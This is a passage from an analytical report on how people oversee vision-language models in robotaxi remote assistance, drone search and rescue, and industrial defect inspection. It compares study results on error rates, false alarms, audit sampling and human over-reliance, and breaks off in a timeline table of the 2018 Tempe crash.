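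A correct answer can also become wrong on the way back to the car. "Is the gap large enough to turn?" may deserve a "yes" when the operator looks and a "no" when the car acts. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LAVQA*, a different group from the DriveBench researchers, built an interface that takes this delay into account. Let τ be the time between the question and the action. The safety of a decision a is the probability that the area the car will occupy does not overlap with the area another road user will occupy at that later moment:

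S(a, τ) = P(no overlap at time t + τ)

A decision counts as safe if S is greater than 1 − λ, where λ is the acceptable risk. The system predicts how nearby vehicles may move, calculates the collision risk for each square of a grid and colours the dangerous squares red in an overhead view. As the assumed delay increases, the red area shifts and the safe area tends to shrink, which shows the operator how quickly an answer will go out of date. Before acting on a command, the car checks that it can still carry it out, and it rejects outdated commands.

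The researchers tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, running each configuration 100 times. In the comparison condition, the operator judged the current scene as if the answer would take effect immediately.

| Manoeuvre | Delay | Collisions, delay ignored | Collisions with LAVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 0.2 s | 100% | 16% |
| Merge | 0.4 s | 100% | 66% |
| Right turn | 0.2 s | 81% | 9% |
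| Right turn | 0.4 s | 97% | 73% |
| Left turn | 0.2 s | 46% | 12% |
| Left turn | 0.4 s | 54% | 37% |

The operator in these runs was a program that called off the manoeuvre when the collision risk exceeded 30%. No person saw the coloured map, so the results don't show whether people would understand it or how long they would spend studying it. The system fills in question templates and contains no VLM, though Xie and colleagues mention adding one as future work.

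The delays tested are also far too short, since a total of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds roughly covers transmission in both directions, while a person takes several seconds to answer. LAVQA already fails in most merges and right turns at 0.4 seconds, so the experiment is better evidence for keeping such questions away from remote operators altogether. The car itself should judge gaps in traffic, just as it should handle emergency braking. Delay probably doesn't explain the wrong answer about the school bus, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past.

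### The dispute over disclosure

The companies argue that remote assistance is limited and advisory, and that figures about it are easy to misread. In its letter, Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the system drives, because the car resolves most of them alone. It adds that the number per mile has fallen. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, says that companies count sessions differently, so comparisons could mislead. Both companies treat the figures as trade secrets. Waymo also cites an outside audit of its remote assistance in 2025, and reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles.

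This last argument is partly persuasive. The crash record reflects how the cars performed with whatever help they received, so it would be good evidence of safety even if they requested help constantly. But it doesn't count the times cars blocked streets or illegally passed buses, and it can't show what would happen if the fleet grew faster than the staff.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office found in its report *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies he wrote to refused to say how often people intervene. The office argues that the public cannot judge the cars' autonomy without this information. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and, according to his office, is preparing legislation. His letter to the companies cited an anonymous former Waymo operator who claimed to have intervened about 30 times a day, while Waymo reported 21 disengagements over more than 600,000 miles in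 2020. The two figures may count different events, but nobody outside Waymo can check without common definitions.

Outsiders also cannot use the size of the staff to infer how often vehicles request help. Waymo's 400,000 trips a week average about 2,400 an hour. If 70 people answered 30-second requests without a pause, they could handle three and a half per trip. The published numbers are therefore consistent with any rate from almost zero to several requests per trip. Motional's letter reports that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now cause about 6%, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

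Some of the criticism is misplaced. Markey's office objects to Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines, who need a local driving licence but not an American one, and to the longer delay in their connection. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Representative Carter separately asked the Transportation Department to investigate the same practice. But the connection adds only a tenth of a second, while a person needs seconds to answer, and the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan. Markey's office acknowledges that no research has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous. Its warning about delays of 300 milliseconds comes from research on remote driving, which would be relevant to Tesla's operators, but Tesla did not provide a figure for its delay.

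The most useful number would be the share of answers that are wrong for each type of question. None of the letters gives it, although Waymo says it measures each assistant's correctness and speed, and removes an assistant's certification after a mistake. Wait times during the busiest hours, including on days like the blackout, would show whether a fleet has enough people. May Mobility's objection is a reason for regulators to define these measures, since the companies cannot produce comparable figures on their own. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the NTSB's final report on the school buses to take 12 to 24 months from the start of the investigation in January 2026.

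## Disaster response: checking the model's report under time pressure

A search for a missing person gets harder with every minute, whereas a robotaxi that needs help can usually wait where it is. Someone who walks at 4 km/h could be anywhere within about 50 square kilometres after an hour, and within about 68 square kilometres ten minutes later. These are upper limits, since few people would walk in a straight line the whole time. Checking a model's judgements takes time, so rescuers have to choose which ones to check.

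### From a photograph to a search team

Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2025), in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, describe drones that look for clues to a missing person. An object detector picks out a possible clue, and the system estimates its location and passes a picture of it to GPT-4o. In their example, the missing person is an elderly man with glasses, and a drone photographs a broken pair on a rock. GPT-4o then works through four stages:

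1. It writes a caption that gives the object, its surroundings and its condition.
2. It compares the caption with the description of the man and rates the clue's relevance, here as "High".
3. It lists areas to search in order of priority, here two stretches of trail and a lake.
4. It assigns the search to the same drone, adds it to a queue for all the drones, or asks a human operator to review the plan.

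If the system sends the operator a question, the drone continues its current task while it waits, so a slow answer doesn't leave it idle.

The reason given for the "High" rating is that the glasses match the description and lay beside a dirt path. The caption mentions a rock but no path. The path may have come from another part of the prompt, but an operator would have to look at the photograph to check.

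If the search continues until a team sets out on foot, some steps are much easier to reverse than others:

| Step | Can someone undo it? | Should a person approve it first? |
|---|---|---|
| The model describes a clue and rates it | Yes, if the system keeps the photograph | No |
| The model ranks areas to search | Yes | No, but a person should be able to reorder them |
| A drone leaves its route to search one | Partly, since it loses flight time | Only if the flight is costly, unlikely to help or enters restricted airspace |
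| The software marks an area as searched | Yes, but only if someone suspects a miss | Yes, before the search moves elsewhere |
| A team sets out on foot | Partly, since it loses time and may meet danger | Yes |
| Someone tells a trapped person which way to go | Not once the person has walked into danger | Yes |

If the model misses a person, the area is marked as searched, nobody is alerted and the search moves away. This risk is easy to overlook. A false sighting usually comes to light when a second drone or a team reaches the spot and finds nothing. A commander can reduce the risk of missing people by having someone check a sample of the pictures from areas the model reported as empty, starting with those taken in shadow or under trees.

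### Dangerous or merely odd

A disaster site is full of things in the wrong place, and many of them are harmless. *Hazard or Anomaly* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLMs can tell dangerous things from odd ones. The researchers generated 610 images of scenes such as construction sites and natural disasters, and labelled each one separately for hazard and anomaly. A scene is hazardous if normal interaction with something in it would realistically cause immediate harm to people or seriously endanger property. It is anomalous if something in it clearly violates what one would expect there. A scene can be hazardous, anomalous, both or neither, and the researchers used equal numbers of each.

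They tested six models: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and three models from the French company Mistral. The prompt contained plain instructions, four worked examples or a series of reasoning steps. Since half the test images showed a hazard, the published scores also imply how often a model raised a false alarm:

| Model and prompt | Share of hazards flagged | Share of flags that were right | False alarms on images without a hazard (implied) |
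|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, examples | 88% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning steps | 96% | 73% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1, examples | 90% | 80% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning steps | 97% | 71% | 40% |
| Ministral 14B, examples | 83% | 75% | 28% |
| Ministral 14B, reasoning steps | 99% | 60% | 66% |

When prompted with reasoning steps instead of examples, all six models flagged more hazards, and a larger share of those flags were wrong. Prompt wording can therefore change an operator's workload as much as the choice of model does. Most pictures from a real search would show no hazard, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags than they did here.

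Each image has two labels. Gemini 3 Flash with examples had the lowest error rate across both, with 23% of labels wrong. The published scores imply that it got the anomaly label wrong on about 31% of images and the hazard label wrong on about 16%, so between 31% and 46% of images had at least one wrong label.

Indukuri and colleagues conclude that VLMs often mistake odd scenes for dangerous ones. In a separate set of photographs, for example, a model mistook ketchup on a person for blood. But the scores for the 610 images don't separate false alarms on odd scenes from those on ordinary ones, so they can't show how much oddness contributed. The researchers prefer such false alarms to missed hazards. That makes sense for a single picture, but a team sent to a false alarm is not available to help someone who is injured.

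The test may also be easier than real work. A few non-experts labelled the images and left out those they could not agree on, but responders also have to deal with ambiguous scenes.

The researchers also gave the models accurate written descriptions in place of the images. With examples in the prompt, the share of hazards flagged fell from 90% to 82% for GPT-4.1 and from 88% to 78% for Gemini 3 Flash. Evidently, an accurate description can leave out what makes a scene dangerous. The drone system described above has this weakness because its later stages receive only the caption, not the photograph. A commander who gets only a summary by radio may have the same problem.

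### Guiding people to an exit

A model could also tell people in danger where to go. *Guide Me Out* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) tested this in a simulation with nine town maps. In each run, a VLM acted as the emergency operator and tried to guide three civilians past 12 threats to an exit. The civilians were also VLMs, with a limited view of their surroundings. Each turn, a civilian moved to a neighbouring point on the map. A run ended when every civilian had reached an exit or met a threat, or after 20 turns.

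The operator either wrote to each civilian individually or sent everyone the same message every one, three or five turns. Each map had 100 runs per condition, and every civilian had a safe route at the start. The main tests used two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-VL-30B.

Individual messages worked better than shared ones. With Gemma on the easy maps, 15.7% of civilians who received short individual messages met a threat, about 31 percentage points less than with a shared message. The message type may not explain the whole difference, because the operator who wrote shared messages could not see where the civilians were.

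When the threats moved at random, Gemma's failure rate with the same individual messages rose from 15.7% to 45.6%. Some points that were safe when the operator wrote the message were no longer safe when the civilian arrived. The operator also sometimes sent civilians back and forth between two points. With fixed threats, these civilians usually ran out of time, but a moving threat could catch them.

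Extra information sometimes made the results worse. When Gonella and colleagues added a written list of the connections between points to the map image, the share of civilians whom Gemma saved with short individual messages fell by almost 28 percentage points, and more civilians ran out of time. With Qwen, the same addition led more civilians into threats. An emergency service that adds a data source to such a system should therefore retest the system.

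The researchers also tried GPT-5.4, a newer commercial model, on one easy and one hard map with fixed threats. These are two of the results from the hard map:

| Guidance | Reached an exit | Met a threat | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short individual messages | 57.7% | 2.3% | 40.0% |
| Shared message every three turns | 53.0% | 16.7% | 30.3% |

The low failure rate is encouraging, but GPT-5.4 was not tested with moving threats, which nearly tripled Gemma's failure rate. Running out of time counts as acceptable because the civilian is unharmed when the simulation ends. In a flood or a spreading fire, leaving 40% of people outside after 20 turns would be a serious failure.

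Gonella and colleagues recommend that the model draft messages and a person check them, since current models aren't reliable enough to work alone. But individual messages are the hardest to check. Guiding three civilians individually for 20 turns takes up to 60 messages, compared with four if the operator sends a shared message every five turns. At ten seconds per message, a person would need ten minutes to approve all 60, and some would be out of date before anyone sent them.

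A person could instead approve the exit and the areas to avoid, and let software block any message that sends someone towards a known threat. The software could also alert the person when the model sends a civilian back and forth. Blocking dangerous messages depends on knowing where the threats are, and the operator in the simulation had a complete view from above, which rescuers rarely have. The simulated civilians also could not ask questions, and they differed only in where they stood and what they could see.

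### What people did with the model's help

If a model's advice is always right, someone who follows it blindly does as well as someone who checks it carefully. A study can therefore measure appropriate reliance only if it gives participants both right and wrong advice, and high trust ratings alone don't show good judgement.

In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, Saha, Rajanasiriyur Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026) tested a VLM assistant that interpreted a simulated drone mission and suggested what to do. Seven people each monitored the mission with and without the assistant. The task lasted about five minutes. With the assistant, average mental demand fell from 2.29 to 1.43 on a 1-to-5 scale, effort from 2.43 to 1.43 and frustration from 2.86 to 1.86. Trust averaged 4.64 out of 5.

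The study doesn't describe any condition in which the assistant gave wrong advice, or report whether participants made better decisions. Lower effort could mean that the assistant removed tedious work or that people stopped checking. Saha and colleagues urge caution because the sample was small.

In *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (Eskandari, Indukuri and colleagues, 2026), 27 people explored a virtual workshop set after an earthquake. A simulated robot had photographed the room, and GPT-4o had labelled the hazards. When a participant came within a metre of a marker, a panel opened with a warning they could read or play aloud.

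GPT-4o found 18 of the 19 hazards, missing only a cylinder hidden behind another object. It also made four false reports. Two described things that were not there, such as a container of flammable liquid. The other two mislabelled real hazards. One of these described an unsecured gas cylinder as "in a safety zone", which could reassure a reader about a real danger. An open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, found only about six of the 19 hazards in the same pictures.

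The participants apparently received some wrong labels, but the researchers didn't measure whether anyone noticed. Participants rated their trust at 4.16 out of 5 on average, and all but one preferred the labelled room. Everyone had explored the same room without labels first, so some of the greater ease they reported may have come from knowing the layout. It would have been more useful to ask each person to list the hazards and then count how many repeated the imaginary container or missed the hidden cylinder.

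The third study, *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (Oveisi and Manjunatha, 2026), recorded where 13 people looked while they played a grid-based rescue game. Players had to find victims whose health was declining, unlock doors and avoid fire. Each person played three 15-minute rounds, two of them with an assistant. The assistant was a text-only language model that received a table of the game's state, so the study shows how people use written advice but not how they respond when a model misreads an image.

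With the assistant, players scored more points and rescued more victims per step, but the total number of victims saved did not rise significantly. Each request for advice also showed players the victims' health, which was otherwise hidden, for five seconds. Some of the improvement may have come from this information, and a simple health display might have produced that part without a language model.

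Players looked less at the game and more at the chat window when they had the assistant. Oveisi and Manjunatha divided them into "experts" and "novices" by their results on two attention tests, so the experts were not professional rescuers. Their figures imply that the drop in time spent looking at the game was about 40% as large for experts as for novices. The researchers interpret this as the experts' habit of checking the advice against the scene.

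That is plausible, because nobody can catch a wrong instruction without looking at the scene. But a player may look and still accept bad advice, and the study did not test deliberately wrong advice. The researchers plan to test wrong and conflicting advice.

### Limits on what drones may decide

Developers can also limit how much a wrong answer changes the search. Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, show why this is needed. They gave a language model a picture of a damaged blue and black bicycle, told it that the missing cyclist rode a red one, and asked whether the bicycle was relevant. The model answered "yes" in one query and "no" in another.

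In their system, called CAIRN, a drone that finds a clue can ignore it, change its own search, ask the other drones for help or leave the decision to an operator. The software also keeps a probability for each search strategy, such as following trails or searching waterways. A clue that supports a strategy changes its probability P as follows:

new P = (1 + α) × old P ÷ total

α is the strength of the clue, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. The strength is a weighted average of the clue's relevance, confidence that the system has identified the object correctly, and confidence in what the clue means for the search. A "High" rating from the language model counts as 0.8 and a "Low" one as 0.1.

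Suppose trails have a probability of 40%, waterways 20% and the other strategies 40% together, and a drone finds a hat in a lake. If all three ratings are high, α is 0.8 and waterways rise to 31%, but trails remain the most likely at 34%, even if the model's answer is wrong. If all three ratings are low, waterways rise only to 22%. But if two drones photograph the same hat and the software counts it twice, waterways reach 45%, so the system needs to recognize that both photographs show the same object.

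If the drones have covered at least 60% of the area for a strategy and found nothing, the software can also reduce that strategy's probability in proportion to the area covered. In the example, covering 60% of the trails would lower their probability from 40% to 21%. This calculation assumes that the drones would certainly have found the person if the person was in the covered area. If they would have found the person only half the time, the correct figure is 32%. A model that often misses people can therefore cause the search to leave the right place too early, although an operator can reset the probabilities.

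CAIRN also uses a language model to list safety and legal concerns and to draft the tasks that need a person, such as approving a flight into prohibited airspace. If the list contains no decision for a person, the software skips that step, so an operator may never be asked about a concern the model overlooked.

The later system by Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues, from the same group, adds a check outside the language model. They call it a cognition envelope. One part estimates how likely the missing person is to be in the proposed area, and another estimates the time and battery power the search would use. If the plan passes, it goes ahead; otherwise, it goes to an operator. For each small square c of the map, the probability depends on two quantities:

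p(c) ∝ R(c) × A(c)

R measures whether the person could have walked there in the time available, given the terrain and their age and fitness. A measures how strongly features such as trails and shorelines attract people of that kind. With invented values for three areas, the calculation looks like this:

| Area | R | A | R × A | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stretch of trail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 54% |
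| Second stretch of trail | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 42% |
| Lake | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 4% |

A proposal to search the lake would probably go to an operator. This is a sensible use of the operator's time, because a real clue in an unlikely place could change the whole search. But the envelope checks only whether the destination is plausible, not whether the model interpreted the photograph correctly. If the glasses belonged to another hiker, a plan to search the first stretch of trail would still pass.

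Other designs require approval before any drone moves. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model breaks a spoken or written command into smaller tasks. Conventional software calculates positions and moves the drones, but only after the operator has previewed and confirmed each movement request. The operator can therefore stop an unwanted flight before it starts, but requests could pile up when several drones find clues at once. Merritt and colleagues warn that strong alerts can narrow an operator's attention and weaken their overview of the mission.

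*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks the operator to approve a complete plan. The operator sees a short summary and the program code that the drones will run, and can also open the model's written reasoning. If the operator rejects the plan, their objection becomes a constraint on the next one. Ten drone operators tested this method and three others in ten simulated disasters, for a total of 400 trials. Compared with conventional commands, the method cut the time per task by 64% and workload scores by 43%, and raised the success rate by 7%. Asking for approval therefore need not slow a search if the model saves more planning time than the operator spends checking.

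Confirmation ensures that the drones run the plan the operator approved. If the operator approves a plan based on a misread image, the drones will still carry out the mistake, so Ji and colleagues go too far when they claim that confirmation completely removes the risk of errors from the language model during execution. Few commanders could check program code during an emergency, so a map of the planned routes and the original photographs would probably help them more.

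### Tests with emergency services

The work by Merritt and colleagues comes closest to field use. They developed and evaluated prototypes with Danish and Spanish emergency services and have shown their system controlling real ground robots and drones. Cleland-Huang and colleagues also report integrating their guardrails into real drones. Such work can show whether a command reaches the right machine and whether the controls suit the way rescuers work. But Merritt and colleagues give no figures for wrong reports or for how often operators caught them, so we can't tell from their demonstrations whether approval prevents mistakes during a real search.

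Emergency services could collect that evidence in exercises with volunteers hidden at known locations. The organizers would plant some misleading clues and check whether the operators rejected them. They would also need to record which volunteers the drones flew over but did not report.

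## Inspection: finding the defects the model missed

When a VLM screens photographs of factory parts, bridges or power lines, the inspector usually sees only the images it flags, and so never sees the defects it misses. To learn how many defects the model misses, a company has to search the images it passed separately, and almost all of those show no defects.

### What reaches the inspector

*Multi-Modal Agents for Power Distribution Defect Detection* (Quan, 2026) describes using a model to inspect power lines. The prompt gives the model a list of equipment and a list of defects, and tells it to answer "No defects" if it finds none. When the model reports a defect, it looks up the severity in a rating standard and can then alert staff or write a report. A "No defects" answer doesn't call for either step. The model also has no correct answer to give when a defect isn't on the list.

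Some systems rank or select images instead. In Yasuno's *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority* (2026), a VLM describes damage to Japanese bridges, and a set of rules turns each description into one of five repair priorities. If the system ranks a bridge too low, an engineer working down the list may still reach it, but late. In *Language-in-the-Loop Culvert Inspection on the Erie Canal* (2025), a VLM proposes which regions to photograph again, and its proposals had 68% agreement with human judgements. A crack outside the chosen regions may never be photographed again.

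In factories, a conventional vision program may decide whether a weld is faulty while the VLM only suggests why, as a software supplier explains in Vision Systems Design's *Vision Language Models (VLMs) Explained*. People then never see the defects that the conventional program misses.

### How many defects the models find

Wallace, Corley and Lwowski (2025), in *InspectVLM*, trained a small VLM for drone inspection, using a collection of 292,341 images of wind turbines, solar farms and buildings. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Multimodal Models Inspect Buildings?*, tested general-purpose models on 487 photographs of building facades. These are some of their results:

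| Task | Model | Recall | Share of reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag turbine and roof images with an anomaly | InspectVLM | 89.5% | 73.6% |
| Locate cracks on turbines | InspectVLM | 19.8% | 16.5% |
| Locate cracks on turbines | Conventional detector | 43.7% | 46.1% |
| Name the defects on a facade | Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 57% |
| Name the defects on a facade | GPT-5.2 Pro | 91% | 63% |
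| Locate defects on a facade | Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 36% |

The models were much better at flagging defects than at locating them. Part of the gap on turbines arises because the models had to locate barely visible cracks, while the flagging task also included large anomalies. InspectVLM sometimes drew a box around most of the image, which leaves the inspector to search the whole image.

Neither study gives a false alarm rate for sound items. Zhong and colleagues picked their test images from categories of defect, so the 57% reflects wrongly named defects and doesn't show how often the model would flag a sound wall. *MonitorVLM-v2* (2026) does report false alarms, for a deployed system that spots breaches of workplace safety rules. The system caught 547 of 732 breaches (75%) and raised a false alarm in 75 of the 130 cases without a breach (58%).

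Small defects can disappear when a model shrinks an image before analysing it. Malikussaid and Gohar (2026), in *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation*, tested three older VLMs that shrink each picture to 336 by 336 pixels. On 70 turbine images of 640 by 640 pixels, the best VLM, GPT-4V, found 22% of the small defects, while a dedicated detector working at full size found 85%. The original drone photographs are 5,280 pixels wide, so a crack ten pixels across could shrink to less than one pixel. Software can cut such a photograph into about 60 overlapping tiles and check each separately, but if each tile had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 45% of defect-free photographs would get at least one.

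Good results on a public benchmark may not carry over to a factory. In *Are Foundation Models Ready for Industrial Defect Recognition?*, Baeuerle, Khanna and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on two sets of images. They used the F2 score, which combines the share of defects caught with the share of flags that were correct, and gives more weight to the first. The model scored 0.99 out of 1 on public photographs of materials such as carpet and wood, but 0.37 on ultrasound images of 231 good and 32 defective electronic components. Flagging every ultrasound image would have scored 0.41. A conventional network trained on such images reached 0.82, so the defects were detectable. A longer prompt, written with the factory's process engineers, lowered Gemini's score to 0.31.

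A larger model doesn't necessarily help. In *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a test on civil infrastructure, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL located defects with an average precision of only 2.4%, compared with about 35% for conventional models trained on the task. The open models Quan tested mostly named fewer than 10% of power-line items correctly when given no examples, and the larger ones did little better. He accepted only answers containing the exact label, so he may have counted some reasonable descriptions as wrong.

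A model that describes defects well may not be good at detecting them. In *InspectorGPT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models on factory products. One called JUDO, which had extra training in reasoning, scored 20 percentage points higher than its base model at describing defects. But it was right only 64.5% of the time about whether a product was defective, compared with 70.5% for the base model. The best model in the study, their own, was right 73.9% of the time. An inspector reading JUDO's reports couldn't tell from the improved descriptions that its detection was worse.

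### Ten defects among 94,915 passed images

Suppose a company takes 100,000 images, of which 100 show a defect, and the model has 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. Those rates would be good by the standards of the studies above.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

At ten seconds per image, an inspector needs about 14 hours to review the flagged images, compared with 278 hours to review all of them. Fewer than 2% of the flagged images show a real defect.

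Calibrated confidence could help the inspector decide which flags to check first, but only if the calibration reflects how rare defects are. *Beyond CLIP* (Megahed and Chen, 2026) tested two models that take images and text and output probabilities instead of sentences. With two reference images per class, the models reached 71% to 100% accuracy in five manufacturing cases. The researchers calibrated the probabilities on equal numbers of sound and defective images. In a plant where one item in 1,000 is defective, an item given a 90% probability of being defective under such a calibration would have only about a 0.9% chance of being defective.

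The obvious way to look for missed defects is to check a random sample of the passed images. Suppose an inspector checks 300 and finds nothing wrong. If a share m of all passed images contained a defect, the probability of a clean sample would be

(1 − m)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when m is about 1%. The clean sample is therefore good evidence that the miss rate among passed images is below 1%, but 1% of 94,915 images is about 950 missed defects. A model that missed 950 defects and found 90 would have a recall below 9%. With the ten misses in the example, the audit would find no defects 97% of the time, so the company would probably get the same result from a good model as from a mediocre one.

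Enlarging the sample improves the recall estimate slowly, because recall is the share of defects the model catches and a random sample of passed images contains hardly any defects. To rule out more than 20 missed defects at the same level of confidence, the inspector would need to check about 13,200 images, or 37 hours of work, and find no defects.

### Inserting known defects

A company can get around this by mixing images with known defects into the stream before the model processes it. *RealityBench* (2026), which tests whether VLMs can document physical work, takes a similar approach. In seven of its simulated environments, 100 random frames contained too few suitable ones to estimate how many a model missed, so the researchers added 50 frames they knew to be suitable.

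If the company inserts 100 known defects and the model flags 90, the 95% margin of error on its recall is approximately

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 5.9 percentage points

Recall is then probably between 84% and 96%. The company can also estimate how many real defects the model missed:

missed = found × (1 − recall) ÷ recall

Given the 90 real defects found among the flags, this implies that the model missed between 4 and 17 more. The random audit of 300 images takes longer to check by hand than the 100 inserted ones, but it could only rule out more than about 950 missed defects.

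The estimate depends on how closely the inserted defects resemble the real ones. An archive of old inspection photographs contains only the defects that someone found, so if every earlier inspection missed the faintest cracks, the measured recall will be too high. If the damage is added digitally, the model may respond to traces of the editing. The model will also look better than it is if the test includes images that its developer used in training.

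Measured recall also depends on the mix of defects in the test. Suppose the model finds 98% of large damage and 40% of hairline cracks. A test with 90 cases of large damage and 10 cracks would give a recall of 92%, but if half the real defects are cracks, recall in practice is 69%. The company should report recall separately for each type of defect. It should also test the model on defects that a physical examination has confirmed, since Yasuno notes that engineers often rate the same bridge damage differently.

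Inserted images also can't test whether the drone photographs every defect. To test that, someone has to place damaged parts where the drone will fly. The company needs a reliable way to withdraw the test cases afterwards, or a system like Quan's could send a crew to repair a fault that doesn't exist.

Once a company knows which defects the model tends to miss, it can aim its audits at them. *MonitorVLM-v2* found that misses were concentrated in rules that depend on faint visual cues, fine details of posture or complicated context. The company can also check images on which two models disagree. Running the same model twice is a poor substitute. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested this on a task where models had to click on the right point in an image. A second run of GPT-6.1 exposed 4 of its 23 errors, while a different model exposed 14. These are small numbers from a different task,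 but they fit the earlier finding that a model's check of its own answer is not independent. A targeted audit finds more defects per hour than a random one, though it can't show how many remain elsewhere.

### People miss rare defects too

The calculation so far assumes that the inspector recognizes every real defect among the flags, but experiments on visual search give good reason to doubt this. When researchers reduced the share of pictures containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff, so expertise doesn't remove it.

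Inspection is more like these experiments than like watching a live feed for a brief signal. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on. People who rarely find a target may still answer "nothing there" too quickly.

The inspector in the example has a similar task, since only 1.8% of the flags are real defects. If they missed 30% of the 90 real defects flagged, they would dismiss 27, nearly three times as many as the model missed. The 30% comes from a laboratory, so the rate at a given plant could be much higher or lower.

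Most simple remedies for missing rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes a series of experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, who tried measures including slowing people down, having two people search together and adding common targets alongside the rare ones. People found more rare targets only when short bursts of frequent targets with feedback were placed between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. This also increased false alarms, which may be acceptable in inspection because an inspector can order a closer look at a suspicious weld.

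More recent experiments have had some success with incentives. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced misses. False feedback about performance has also helped, but an employer that deceived its inspectors every day would almost certainly lose their trust.

Inserted defects are more promising for measuring inspectors' performance than for improving it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known targets did not make screening more sensitive than having two people screen the images. A company can measure performance by counting how many inserted defects reach the final report. In the example, 100 insertions would raise the share of defects among the flags from 1.8% to about 3.5%. That increase may lead inspectors to do slightly better during the test than on an ordinary day, so inserting a few defects all the time is safer than inserting many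 at once.

### Checking the flags or inspecting independently

An inspector who sees only the flags forms a chain with the model, and a defect gets through if either of them misses it. In an independent double inspection, the inspector examines every image without knowing the model's answer, and a report from either counts. A defect then gets through only if both miss it. Using the same assumptions, with 10% missed by the model and 30% by the inspector, the results are:

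| Arrangement | Images the inspector checks | Time | Defects found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks the flags | 5,085 | 14 hours | 63 |
| Independent double inspection | 100,000 | 278 hours | 97 |

The figure of 97 holds only if the inspector is no more likely to miss the defects the model missed than any others. If both tend to overlook the same faint cracks, the figure falls towards 90. It also requires someone to examine the actual part whenever the model or the inspector reports a defect. If a colleague settles the disagreement by glancing at the same photograph, some of the defects will be missed after all.

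In a third arrangement, the inspector looks at every image with the model's answer displayed beside it. This takes about as long as an independent inspection but may find fewer defects, because an inspector inclined to trust the model will look less carefully at an image marked "No defects". Any defects missed this way would be among the ten that only the inspector could still catch. None of the VLM evaluations above measures how many defects inspectors miss for this reason. A company can avoid most of the risk by having the software record the inspector's judgement before it shows the model's answer.

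Few companies would pay for 278 hours of inspection to find 34 more defects in floor tiles, but the cost may be justified for parts whose failure could kill someone. A company could also inspect only a random batch independently. But at one defect per 1,000 images, a batch of 2,000 would contain about two, so the company would also need to insert defects to measure how often the model or the inspector misses them.

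## Why people follow wrong outputs and reject right ones

If a model reports a crack that isn't there and an inspector orders a repair, the inspector has made a commission error by acting on wrong advice. If the model passes a cracked part and the inspector doesn't look at it, the inspector has made an omission error by missing something the system did not flag. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, attribute both to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Remedies for commission errors often do nothing about omissions, because an inspector can check a reported crack but gets no sign that a missed one needs checking.

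Both errors are forms of over-reliance, which is something a person does, while trust is a state of mind. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. For example, a remote assistant with 20 cars waiting may accept an answer they doubt. People may also choose not to rely on a system they trust. Chiatti, Piccolo and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Vision-Language Models*, give the example of drivers who change gear themselves even if they think an automatic gearbox would do it better. High trust ratings, like those in the disaster-response studies, are therefore weak evidence of what people will do when the system is wrong.

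Chiatti and colleagues also found that studies of trust in VLMs rarely involve users. Most of the evidence on reliance comes from studies of older automation, or of advice about tables and simple signals.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed what the software and the operator in the driver's seat did in the last six seconds:

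| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected an object but did not classify it as a pedestrian | Was looking down |
| 3.9 | Had not predicted a collision | Was looking down as the car left a curve and the pedestrian came into normal view |
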